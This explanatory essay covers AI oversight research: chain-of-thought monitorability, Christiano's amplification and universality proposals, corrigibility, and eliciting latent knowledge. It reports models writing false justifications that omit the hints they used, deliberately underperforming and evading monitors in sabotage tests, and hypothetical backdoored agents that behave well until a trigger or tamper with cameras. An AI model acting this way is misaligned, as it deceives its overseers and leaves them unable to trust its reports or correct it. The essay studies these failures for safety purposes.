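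Researchers can test whether the text mentions what influenced an answer by planting the influence themselves, which puts them in the position of a Hugh who already knows *z*. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers without mentioning the hints, as Arthur does when he is rewarded only for approval.

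Omitting a hint doesn't always make an explanation false, since the hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. The same report covers a July 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, which found that for some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the hint test had rejected. The low percentages therefore mean that the texts are incomplete, but the texts mislead less often than the percentages suggest. An omission can still be a problem for Hugh, because a story can come with an accurate account of its themes that doesn't mention its source.

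Davies and Bearman describe three ways the text can fail to match the computation. A model may settle on an answer and then construct reasons for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words mean little. It may also hide content in its choice of words. Researchers can look for hidden content by rewording the text and checking whether performance drops, but this test doesn't detect made-up reasons. No single test detects all three failures, and none of the three leading developers that Davies and Bearman examined (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) reports a full set of tests.

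OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at that point, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often overall, and it saw no evidence of messages hidden in the reasoning text. Most of the worrying results came from tests that told the model to evade monitors, so they show what it can do but are weak evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways of auditing a model that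 go beyond its chain of thought.

The trend may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measured how much models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training and some design changes increased the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. The researchers called these measures imperfect but expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in the institute's own tests.

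More information can also make an overseer worse. In a simulated security test that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the complete chain of thought. OpenAI's technical documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason why the reviewer did worse with the chain of thought. AISI pointed to the risk that models from the same family share blind spots, which would also be a risk for an explainer that closely resembles the agent. In other experiments, reading the chain of thought helped monitors find problems they had missed from the actions alone.

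## Amplification: understanding each small step instead of the whole

Even if Arthur told Hugh everything it knew about a new reactor, Hugh might not be able to understand it. In Christiano's 2016 proposals, Hugh therefore judges only one step in the work that leads to the design, such as which question to ask next or whether two partial answers fit together, and doesn't have to understand the finished design.

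### One operation at a time

In ALBA, the 2016 training scheme, a capable agent is a long, slow computation that a weaker agent controls one operation at a time. The weaker agent looks at part of the computation's current state and picks the next operation, such as writing a note, running a short program or asking a copy of itself a question. The scheme works only if a single operation is easier to judge than the whole computation.

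Few people can tell at a glance, for example, whether 4,736 × 829 is 3,926,144, but anyone who knows the times tables can check each line of the long multiplication.

The right operation may also be independent of the rest of the policy. Someone who has to multiply 9 by 6 should write 4 and carry 5, whatever the next person does with the carry, and even if an earlier slip means that the 6 should have been a 7. The rook sacrifice, by contrast, is good only if the player finds the rest of the fifteen moves, so Hugh can't rate it without predicting how Arthur will play them. If Hugh had to rate every operation by its effect on the final result, he would need to know how the rest of Arthur's policy behaves, and training keeps changing that. His job would then be about as hard as judging the whole computation.

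Some thinking can't be divided into steps that can each be judged correct on their own. For example, whether a line of play deserves an hour of study depends on what the rest of the program can do with the result.

*Capability amplification* gives a simple example of how small steps add up. A question-answering system can't say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person has twenty seconds to find out with the system's help. She asks how to measure solubility, and it tells her to measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water. She asks two more questions and learns that a liter of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar, so she answers that sugar is about six times as soluble. She could do this without knowing any chemistry, as long as she saw from the first answer that she needed two numbers.

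Christiano then extended the limit to a day and supposed that the system answers in one second, which would let her consult it up to 86,400 times. In the fullest version, copies of the system share a large external memory. One copy can give another a document's location and a question about it without reading the document itself. A group of copies can therefore work on material too large for any one of them, so it's possible that none of them knows everything it contains.

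### One round, step by step

ALBA and its successors alternate amplification, in which Hugh works with copies of the current Arthur, and distillation, in which engineers train a faster Arthur on the result. One round goes like this:

1. Hugh receives a question. He thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help, and gives it to a copy of Arthur. He has to understand the original question well enough to see what would help, but he doesn't need to know the answer.
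2. The copy answers. Hugh sees the answer without the reasoning behind it, so he has to decide whether to rely on it, ask another copy to check it, or try a different question.
3. After a few of these exchanges, Hugh answers the original question. He has to see how the partial answers support his conclusion.
4. Engineers train a new Arthur to do quickly what Hugh and the copies did slowly.
5. The new Arthur becomes the assistant for the next round.

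If the engineers use approval to train the new Arthur at the fourth step, the new Arthur proposes an answer and Hugh rates that answer with the help of the old copies. This is the 2014 design with a stronger overseer. It brings back the problem of informed oversight, because Hugh has to learn whatever the new Arthur knew about its proposal.

If the engineers use imitation, the new Arthur learns to predict the answer that Hugh and the copies gave. Nobody rates anything, and Hugh needs to see only his own working. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this imitative amplification and defines it as repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who can consult the model. In the overview's full proposal, the person and the model also act as overseer, together inspecting the model whenever the target of the imitation changes, because a network might learn to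 give the right answers by a process that nobody intended.

Hugh can also give approval at the first step. Once Arthur is capable enough, it can choose the smaller questions itself, and Hugh can rate its choices. This is close to the internal approval that Christiano hoped for in 2014.

Suppose Hugh always asks three smaller questions and each new Arthur copies its teachers perfectly. The first Arthur is useless, so the first round only teaches its successor to answer as Hugh would alone. Arthur answers like a team of four Hughs after the second round, thirteen after the third, and 29,524 after the tenth. Hugh never looks at more than one question and three answers in any round.

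### A question that nobody answers whole

Christiano and colleagues sketched how one might divide up a realistic question, the choice between two designs for a public transit system. Suppose the designs are a tramway and a metro line, and five copies share the work. The figures in the table are invented.

| Copy | What it learns | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Timetables | The planned timetables for both lines | The metro saves 9 minutes a trip |
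| Usefulness | 20 million trips a year, 9 minutes a trip, £15 as the value of an hour | The metro is worth £45 million a year more |
| Cost | The metro costs £600 million more to build and £6 million a year more to maintain, with interest at 4% | The metro costs £30 million a year more |
| Risk | A 1 in 10 chance that water in the tunnel adds £500 million, with interest at 4% | Add £2 million a year to the metro's cost |
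| Final answer | £45 million, £30 million and £2 million | Build the metro, which comes out £13 million a year ahead |

The copy that gives the final answer can see how the three totals support that answer, but it has never seen a timetable and doesn't know what could make a tunnel flood. The copy that read the timetables may not know that anyone is choosing between the two lines.

Suppose the timetable copy forgot that metro passengers spend three minutes walking down to the platform. The true saving is 6 minutes a trip, worth £30 million a year, and the tramway is better by £2 million. The copy at the top would have found either figure plausible, so the mistake would be caught only if somebody thought to ask another copy to check the timetables. The £15 is one copy's value judgment about other people's time, and it too would go unchecked unless somebody thought to question it. Christiano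 and colleagues acknowledged that combining the partial answers requires such judgments, and hoped that the agent would learn them while it learned to be competent.

The metro is a fairly easy case, because one planner could read the whole file in a month. *Capability amplification* describes a much harder one, in which people who have never seen calculus must together write a very good textbook on general relativity, each working for only a day. Nobody can learn the theory from scratch in a day, so the understanding has to be spread across many people, who must still write individual sentences that convey it correctly. Christiano said this sounded hard. He thought that ideas slightly too complicated for any one participant were the most interesting obstacle to amplification, and that the usual ways of organizing collaboration mostly didn't address it.

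He also described knowledge that no division of labor can recover. Suppose someone's brain contains a random rule that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to learn the rule is to read him a string, one bit per second, and hear his answer. A procedure that lasts an hour can't find his answer for a string that takes two hours to read. A doctor's or a translator's trained judgment isn't random like this, but people may likewise be able to use it only by giving the expert the whole case.

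### An overseer who does not know the subject

If nobody understands the whole, Hugh needs a protection that doesn't depend on judging it. In June 2017, Christiano proposed that Hugh rely on how the agent treats him. Christiano wanted AI systems to help their users stay informed, find and correct the systems' mistakes, and keep control of the users' own resources. He called such systems corrigible, using the word more broadly than in discussions that were mostly about obeying an off switch.

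On this argument, Hugh can know nothing about reactors and still oversee an Arthur that designs one, provided that Arthur keeps him informed. Hugh can't judge the choice of coolant, but he can judge whether Arthur has told him what happens if it leaks, whether the builders could stop halfway, and whether Arthur would change the design if he asked. Christiano thought that keeping Hugh informed was also easier for Arthur to get right, because it takes much less ability to predict whether a plan would mislead Hugh than to invent a misleading plan. He concluded that an agent clever enough to deceive Hugh should be clever enough to know that Hugh would object.

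This matters for amplification because no round copies Hugh perfectly, and small errors about what he values could add up over ten rounds. According to the crater argument, though, an Arthur with a slightly wrong idea of Hugh's wishes would still let Hugh correct it, and would build a successor that follows his actual wishes. Christiano compared a series of such agents to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam, where any slip means a fall. Only a large error would take the agents out of the ravine. He added that he should have argued for this property in earlier essays, instead of for agents whose preferences match the user's.

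But keeping Hugh informed takes skill. An adviser that omits a crucial fact because it doesn't realize the fact matters hasn't deceived anyone, and the copy that forgot the walk to the platform could have been perfectly corrigible. Christiano also conceded that learned corrigibility, like anything a machine learns, might fail in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky similarly feared that a system would seem corrigible while it was less intelligent than people, then behave in unforeseen ways when it reconsidered the principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano replied that the system wouldn't treat corrigibility as a principle to consider, because training would have built it into the way the system reasons.

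### Overseers with large and small inputs

How well Hugh can judge a step also depends on how much of the material he sees. William Saunders pointed out in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that readers could interpret the overseer in Christiano's essays in two quite different ways.

The first is what Saunders calls a high-bandwidth overseer, a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day for each task and reads as much of the material as time allows. She understands a request much as a colleague would. She knows what commuting is like, so if she gets the metro timetables, she may notice that the walk to the platform is missing, although nobody asked about it. But anything she can read might also corrupt her. A misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat could sway one copy of her, which could then pass it on to other copies in its answers. The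 more copies work on a problem, the more likely one of them is to encounter such an argument or threat.

A low-bandwidth overseer sees only short messages from a fixed set, and copies can pass longer material to one another without reading it. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and that one of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't be. Saunders calculated that these correspond to roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. People could in principle check what the overseer does with every message in the smaller set, but not in the larger one. At a minute per message, checking the smaller set would take about 830 working years, so a large company could do it in one year.

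Saunders pointed out that if people can check the response to every message, they can also write all the responses down and replace the overseer with a lookup table. So if a large collection of lookup tables couldn't do a task, low-bandwidth overseers couldn't do it either.

A lookup table understands nothing, so all the understanding has to come earlier, from the people who decide how to break a task into ten-word pieces and what to do with each piece. Saunders concluded that in this version, the AI would not really learn to reason from people. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that. Much of what they know would be lost. For example, someone's feel for a whole paragraph is little help in translating it when each overseer sees only one phrase. Christiano accepted that such overseers would translate worse than a person, and thought it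 would be enough if they understood how to use outside translators safely.

Christiano was more hopeful about pictures. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about what an image shows. One might claim that it's a cat because it has pointed ears, and support this by saying that two lines at the edge of the left ear meet at an angle of 60 degrees. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could classify the image by following the same chain of claims in reverse. Three rounds among people who know the idea are a very small test, but they show how a judge who sees at most one pixel could reach a correct verdict about the picture.

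Saunders also gave an example of a division that looks sensible but does harm. Suppose an overseer splits "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" Even if the copies answer both questions very well, the resulting action is chosen to suit an approximate model of Hugh, which could be wrong, and the plan doesn't include asking him. Neither copy can see this fault because it comes from how the question was split, so whoever decides how to divide a question has to understand more than those who answer the parts.

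After working this out, Saunders was more nervous about the approach. He warned readers who found the scheme plausible because they pictured a thoughtful human overseer not to count Christiano's confidence as further support, since that confidence was mainly about overseers with small inputs.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky wrote a long summary of his doubts on 16 March 2018. MIRI (2018) published it on its blog on 19 May as *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Christiano accepted that all the difficulties were real, but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how hard they were.

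Yudkowsky mainly doubted that many limited reasoners could together understand something that none of them understands individually, and still control what the group does with it. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols. Yudkowsky allowed that the system as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't make it order the food he would like. Christiano had once described to him a large group of people who each live for one day and route messages to one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". In his view, a person's good intentions affect only what that person understands, so the group wouldn't inherit its members' good intentions.

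For a test case, he chose Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the error curves without computing the full table of second derivatives. He imagined agents who start out knowing only arithmetic, can get as far as algebra by the end of the day, and then stop. He saw no way for any number of them, working one after another, to invent this method unless they were in effect running an intelligent program that they didn't understand, like a dog trained to work the controls of a computer. He picked this method because, unlike second derivatives, which can be explained as acceleration, it has no everyday counterpart that the agents could pass on as a metaphor.

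Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. But he argued that a system turns against its users only if something in it is optimizing for a result they wouldn't want. He planned to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such optimization, and repeat. In the metro example, the copies' ignorance can produce a wrong answer, but a wrong answer would reliably benefit a particular landowner only if some part of the process were working toward that.

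Harmful optimization may not require anyone to intend it, because the optimizer's curse also applies when copies search thousands of designs for the one that the copy at the top rates highest. Yudkowsky likewise expected that an AI much smarter than a group of people with IQs of 90 would manipulate them if engineers trained it to get high ratings from them. Christiano accepted that well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimization together, and said that amplification works only if it avoids this. He thought the disagreement was really about how far people can divide up mental work.

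A reader challenged Christiano on this in the comments. The reader found it plausible that 100,000 scientists, each thinking for a week in turn, could match one scientist thinking for a year. But the reader expected that if a trillion scientists had ten minutes each, none could hold enough of the problem in mind, and they would have to act like transistors in a machine. Christiano answered that people can divide the representation of an idea as well as the work on it. One person can be responsible for one condition a theory has to meet, a second person for another, and a third can reason about whatever theory meets both. He claimed that anything people can write down formally can be divided this way, and that intuition only gets them to the conclusion faster.

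He granted that the group might then have to search blindly for ideas that an individual would reach by insight, and that such a search could turn up an idea that works as an attack on whoever evaluates it. He thought the group could also divide up the checking for this danger. The reader's worry about transistors applies here too, because the people checking would also have ten minutes each.

Yudkowsky was most interested in exact imitation. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, which isn't true of an agent that learns to earn that person's approval. But he thought that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For instance, it would be easier to build a Go program that beats Shūsaku, a nineteenth-century master, than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. A less exact imitation could include unwanted behavior along with the wanted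 kind. His example was a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and also makes the computer's memory chips send out cellphone signals. It's far harder to check that a program does nothing else than to check that it solves the cube.

Christiano didn't think perfect imitation was plausible either. He planned to have a smarter overseer inspect the weaker agent's thinking for hidden extras, and to search separately for situations in which the agent would behave badly. He said that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either of these was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. So even with imitation and small steps, the overseer still had to know what the agent knew, as in 2016. Christiano suggested testing whether people can divide up mental work by running experiments on simple tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

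### The 2018 experiments and later tests

Christiano and colleagues published the first experiments in October 2018. They used five toy problems, and a short algorithm they wrote, rather than a person, divided each question into smaller ones. A network learned to imitate the algorithm, so the researchers needed to run the algorithm itself no more than 24,000 times for any task.

| Task | Typical question | Calls to the hand-written algorithm |
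|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after a shuffle of 64 items has been repeated *k* times? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to one another? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links? | 24,000 |
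| Wildcard search | What do the values of all entries that match a pattern add up to? | 10,000 |

In the first task, suppose the question is where item 5 ends up after 13 shuffles. The algorithm queries an agent for where item 5 is after 6 shuffles and gets 40. It then queries the agent for where item 40 is after another 6 and gets 22. Finally, it looks up where a single shuffle sends item 22, so it never sees the whole shuffle. The agent's answers are random at first. It learns to copy the answers to the easiest questions, which makes it possible to answer slightly harder ones, and so on.

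The researchers compared this agent with one trained on the correct answers, which an ordinary computer program can work out. The agent without correct answers learned almost as quickly, but it needed about twice as much computation per question. The agent trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. For most real problems no program can supply the correct answers, so it was encouraging that training stayed stable without them.

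The experiments are now mostly of historical interest, and they didn't test what Hugh has to understand. Each step was right because the researchers understood the tasks completely and wrote the rules themselves. They pointed out that the results don't show whether people can divide up interesting real problems. The agent also learned by imitation, so nobody approved anything, although the researchers suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward. More importantly for Hugh, they noted that the division into steps is only a way of producing training examples, and that the finished agent may solve the problem in a completely different way. Hugh could have understood every step used to train Arthur and still not understand how Arthur reaches its answers.

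In the comments on Yudkowsky's challenge, Christiano predicted that within one or two years there would be good demonstrations that people could break a task like inventing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces. When a reader asked two years later, he said he didn't think they had appeared. He saw reasonable progress on easier questions, including some in physics, but much slower progress than he had hoped. He told readers to count it as further evidence against him if things didn't look much better after another year.

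In 2021, researchers at OpenAI tested a simple form of the idea with people as judges. They trained a language model to summarize passages of a book, then to summarize those summaries, until it had one summary of the entire book. Raters could compare each summary with the short text it condensed, without having read the book. The final summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human summaries for only about one book in twenty. A book is also much easier to divide up than an invention, because its passages already exist and come in order.

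Byrnes rejects the whole approach in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. He expects AI systems trained this way to matter about as much to the arrival of superintelligence as internet search engines do. He bases this on arguments about what imitation can teach a machine, and reports no new experiments.

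## Universality: a formal version of the requirement

Copies of Arthur give Hugh more help, but the group may still know less than the system it oversees. The 2016 condition on Hugh's ratings couldn't settle whether it does, because it referred to "what A knows" and nobody had said what it means for a trained network to know something. In early 2019 Christiano tried to define this. Roughly, he called an overseer universal if it is better informed than any simpler computation. He compared such an overseer to a universal computer, which can run any other machine's program with only a modest slowdown. He hoped that an overseer only slightly more powerful than Arthur could know everything Arthur knows.

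### What a computation believes

To find out what the overseer believes, Christiano would simply ask it, in a fixed language such as English. Asking works only if the system answers honestly, and Arthur may not. An outsider can ascribe beliefs to Arthur in other ways:

- Work out which beliefs would explain the answers it gives.
- Assume that it has some aim, and work out what it must believe to act as it does. If a chess program that is trying to win gives up a rook, it presumably believes that the sacrifice wins.
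- Look at what its output depends on. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number weren't prime, then in a sense it knows that 113,327 is prime.

Christiano didn't choose among these ways of ascribing beliefs. The overseer has to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to Arthur, or to a part of Arthur. A silly method, such as one that credits a calculator with opinions about God, does no harm because it doesn't make the overseer's task harder. The methods to exclude are those that do the hard work of finding the answer themselves. For example, one could claim that a program that answers yes to every question believes Fermat's Last Theorem, but the program did nothing to find out whether the theorem is true. Christiano had no precise test for "reasonable" and considered this the most informal part of his definition.

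### Epistemic dominance

The overseer can't be more accurate than Arthur on every question, because Arthur may guess a lottery number correctly. Good evidence can also mislead. In the two-box example, an overseer who notices the scratch on box A will do worse than one who misses it if the diamond happens to be in box B.

Christiano therefore made the comparison from the viewpoint of an observer, such as the engineers who must decide whether to rely on the overseer. Write E for the engineers' estimates, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for the estimates ascribed to Arthur. The overseer epistemically dominates Arthur, in the engineers' eyes, if

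E[ *X* | Φ(E₁, E₂) ] = E[ E₁[*X*] | Φ(E₁, E₂) ]

for every quantity *X* that stays within fixed limits and every suitable Φ. Here Φ(E₁, E₂) stands for some piece of information about what the overseer and Arthur believe, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the engineers' best estimate of *X* once they have that information. The right side is the estimate they then expect the overseer to give. In words, whatever the engineers learn about the two sets of beliefs, they agree with the overseer.

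Suppose the engineers learn that the overseer puts the chance that Arthur's story is a copy at 10%, while Arthur's internal workings imply 90%. If the overseer dominates Arthur, the engineers should still say 10%. If they would instead say 50% or 90%, Arthur's beliefs contain something the overseer has missed, and the overseer doesn't dominate Arthur.

A suitable Φ is, roughly, one that somebody could confirm by checking finitely many estimates to limited precision. Christiano thought he needed at least some restriction of this kind to avoid paradoxes when *X* depends on the overseer's own answers.

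Since Arthur could be more complex than any fixed overseer, Christiano defined a family of overseers, written A[C], whose resources depend on the computation C they oversee. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, the stated beliefs of A[C] dominate the beliefs any reasonable method ascribes to C. In the idealized version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. In the practical version, it can also use C itself as a hint, for instance by sharing the network's internal numbers throughout training.

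### Why a universal overseer would solve informed oversight

Suppose Hugh and his assistants form a universal overseer. As in the 2016 essays, they reward each action with their best estimate of its true value, so *r*(*a*) = E₁[*U*(*a*)]. Arthur compares two actions and takes *a*₁ because *r*(*a*₁) is higher than *r*(*a*₂). Now put *X* = *U*(*a*₁) − *U*(*a*₂) into the definition, and let Φ be the fact that *a*₁ has the higher reward:

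E[ *U*(*a*₁) − *U*(*a*₂) | Φ ] = E[ *r*(*a*₁) − *r*(*a*₂) | Φ ] > 0.

The engineers therefore also expect *a*₁ to be the better action. Learning what Arthur privately believed about *a*₁ wouldn't change this, because Φ can include those beliefs and the engineers would still agree with the overseer. If Arthur knows that its story is a copy, the overseer knows too and gives the story a low rating.

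The argument assumes that the overseer is universal and reports its honest estimates. It also assumes that training succeeds, so that Arthur always takes the action with the higher reward, and that Arthur continues to do so in use. This last assumption is strong. Arthur might have learned to behave well until it sees the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Its behavior during training would be perfect, and the overseer could know everything Arthur knew at the time, because Arthur needn't yet "know" that it will misbehave later.

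Christiano addresses this danger with a separate search for situations in which an agent would behave badly. The searcher could describe a situation, such as "the factors of RSA-2048 have just appeared", without producing the factors, but it would still have to understand Arthur well enough to think of the situation.

Even if every assumption holds, the conclusion is about what the engineers expect, and they can be wrong. Christiano accepted this. He argued that people worry about AI because they have reasons to expect something bad, so a technique that removes those reasons has dealt with the problem that prompted the work. He gave the example of a computer design with a backdoor. If the agent knows that the backdoor would work, a universal overseer knows it too.

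### What the overseer would have to recover

Christiano tested the idea on computations that resemble machine learning. They search through programs until they find one, *f*, that correctly answers a set of old questions, then use *f* to answer new ones. Its record gives people good reason to trust *f*, so the overseer can't ignore what *f* has found.

In the easiest case, *f* reasons from axioms. One might be that Bob's eyes twitch more often when he is lying. Suppose the old questions come from 90 hands of poker. Bob bluffed in 30 of them and twitched in 18 of those, and he twitched in 12 of the other 60. The overseer recovers what *f* knows like this:

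1. It follows *f*'s reasoning on the old hands and asks how well the axiom explains them. If the axiom is that Bob twitches on 60% of bluffs and 20% of honest bets, these records are about 1,200 times as likely as they would be if he twitched a third of the time whatever he held.
2. It updates its opinion. Even if it began by thinking the axiom a hundred times less likely than the alternative, it now favors the axiom by about twelve to one.
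3. It applies the axiom to a new hand. Bob bluffs one time in three, and now he has twitched, so the chance that he is bluffing is 60%.

An overseer that stopped at one in three would fail the test, because the engineers would agree with *f* instead once they saw the records.

The second case is harder. Here *f* answers questions by simulating, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. The overseer can check the physics against the old questions in much the same way. But a reasonable observer might also say that *f* has extensive beliefs about Alice and Bob, such as which of them is angry, although its memory contains only the positions of atoms. To match those beliefs, the overseer needs what Christiano called a bridging hypothesis, which connects the atoms to facts about people. The overseer could try many such hypotheses and favor those that also explain other things it knows, for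 example that the shape labelled "Bob" moves its mouth whenever the real Bob is on record as speaking. Christiano hoped, without proof, that finding the bridge wouldn't be much harder than finding the physics, because physics that answers questions about people must already encode part of the connection.

Christiano worried more about programs that work for no reason a person would recognize. In his example, *f* forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and reading off one entry. The overseer can learn from experience to trust that entry, but the other entries may also describe the world, and the overseer has to discover what they refer to. He thought a careful reasoner probably could do this, but called the discussion speculative.

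### What the model knows and what it does

Christiano said that the overseer needs only the facts the model knows, which is less than a full understanding of what the model does, so it doesn't have to reverse engineer the whole network. For example, a linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, even if the user couldn't choose the numbers in its equation by hand.

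The overseer may also rely on an intuition simply because it works. A universal Hugh could choose a box based on the wood-grain records, though a strict reading of the 2015 rule forbids this. He would need to know more only if the process behind the pattern reflected further facts that the records couldn't confirm. The dangerous example is a process that makes true statements to earn trust it plans to exploit later.

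In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu doubted that a group of people who divide up their reasoning in words could meet even this standard. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down nearly 3,900 results, many of which came to him in flashes that he couldn't explain. Later mathematicians have proved almost all of them, but Zhu knew of none who could reason as Ramanujan did. A universal HCH would have to match a theorem-proving program with similar intuitions. Zhu thought explicit reasoning could check such results but might not be able to generate them.

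A commenter suggested that HCH could reverse engineer the program, but suspected that the resources required might grow much faster than those needed to run it. Such growth would defeat Christiano's aim of an overseer only slightly more powerful than the agent. Christiano allows for intuitions that work, which answers part of Zhu's doubt because HCH could trust the program's record. This doesn't help with other implications of the program's intuitions that nobody can check.

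### Whose trust, and in what?

Because dominance depends on the observer, an overseer may be universal for one person and not for another. The engineers have to prefer the overseer's beliefs to their own as well as to Arthur's, so it must know everything they know. Wei Dai pointed out that the equation fails for an observer who has just thought of a random number, unless the overseer knows the number too. Christiano agreed that this was a flaw and wanted a definition without it. Under this definition, engineers at Google could conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well, while the users disagree because they hold different beliefs.

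The problem is worse for overseers who see only short messages, because they can be universal only from the perspective of someone who knows as little as they do. Wei Dai saw no reason to trust that person's judgment. Christiano replied that he would be fairly happy to learn that someone ignorant of chemistry would expect an AI to do well, though he thought a better definition would never lead to such a conclusion.

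An overseer can also meet the definition by being persuasive and wrong. The equation holds if its arguments would convince the engineers whatever else they learned, even if those arguments are false. Rohin Shah noticed this problem. As he understood it, the plan was to limit what the people inside the overseer can read and have HCH check its own records for signs of manipulation. In Christiano's sketch, a filtered version of HCH looks for the best argument that a record is suspect and judges that argument. It repeats the check three times, and the majority result decides. Repetition protects against occasional random failures, but much less against an argument that gets past every check.

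Evan Hubinger's *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019) describes another gap. If a system that deceives its programmers is replaced with a table listing what it would have said for every input, the table does the same harm. But the table has no hidden reasoning, so a method that looks for beliefs only in its internal workings would miss the problem. Real networks aren't giant tables, but training can similarly store the results of a harmful calculation without the calculation itself. This could happen when a powerful amplified system is distilled into a smaller one.

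Christiano's definition covers any computation, including an entire training run, and one of his practical versions follows the network through training. Hubinger thought it would be easy to change the definition so that a system inherits the beliefs of whatever produced it. He noted that the practical consequence is harder to deal with, because researchers who could read a finished network perfectly might still have no guarantee unless they could read the process that trained it.

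### What became of the programme

Nobody has shown that any system is universal. Christiano's candidates included HCH, max-HCH and a debate between two AI systems with a human judge. He doubted that any of them would qualify if the people involved could read arbitrary material, and he thought the practical versions all needed an additional mechanism. The definition got little discussion, and its central term, "reasonable", remained informal.

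Christiano's later work took a different approach to the same question. In *My research methodology* (2021), he wrote that most techniques for avoiding a deceptive AI depend on what neural networks happen to learn, and that he wanted one that works whatever they learn. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model in some sense knows this, and the problem is to get that knowledge out of it. The strategies in the report fail to match the model's internal concepts with human ones, and the same difficulty makes the simulated room hard.

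The report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group that describes its current work as theoretical research on formal mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do. In *returning to arc*, Christiano announced that he was back as executive director after a period away. He planned to develop such explanations and use them to detect misaligned behavior, which he called an ambitious bet. ARC later credited a new idea, the Matching Sampling Principle, with leading to a series of concrete technical problems and progress on them.

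The outside review *Heuristic explanations* describes the current goal as predicting the distribution of a network's outputs, with a guarantee, at least as accurately as running it on samples would. This is narrower than universality because the method has to match only what sampling reveals, not all the knowledge in the network. Researchers hope to use it to estimate the chance of rare failures. If a network misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random samples will miss the failure 99.9% of the time.

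## Can an overseer refuse whatever it does not understand?

Nobody has built an overseer that reliably knows everything its agent knows, so Arthur will sometimes propose an action that Hugh can't judge. Hugh could refuse, as the 2015 rule recommends. Wei Dai defended this policy in 2019 comments on one of Christiano's essays about designing rewards. He didn't see why informed oversight was an important problem, because an overseer who can refuse any action he doesn't understand doesn't seem to need to know everything the agent knows.

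### Dai's case for refusing

Under Dai's plan, Hugh gives a low rating to any action whose rationale he can't see. This limits Arthur to Hugh's level, but Dai expected the limit to be temporary, since the next round of amplification gives Hugh stronger assistants. Hugh might refuse an action in one round and approve it two rounds later. If refusing is still too limiting, Arthur can submit an explanation with each proposed action for Hugh to use as a hint.

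By "understand," Dai meant only that Hugh can see for himself that the action is good, even if he can't say why. For example, Arthur's explanation could be that the action has always worked, with an invitation to check the records.

He also suggested that Hugh could test any proposal by asking how much he would approve of it if he had thought of it himself. Hugh would sometimes approve something with bad consequences that he hadn't foreseen, but he makes the same kind of mistake when he decides things alone.

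Dai guessed that Arthur's advantage came from memory. Arthur has learned from every past example in training, while Hugh starts from the same fixed knowledge each time he rates a proposal. If so, Hugh could be given access to the past examples too.

### Christiano's objections

In his 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano described an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. Its overseers can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or reject it and give up such designs permanently. He noted that this can happen long before AI matches people in every field, because a system may be far ahead of them in one field and behind in most others.

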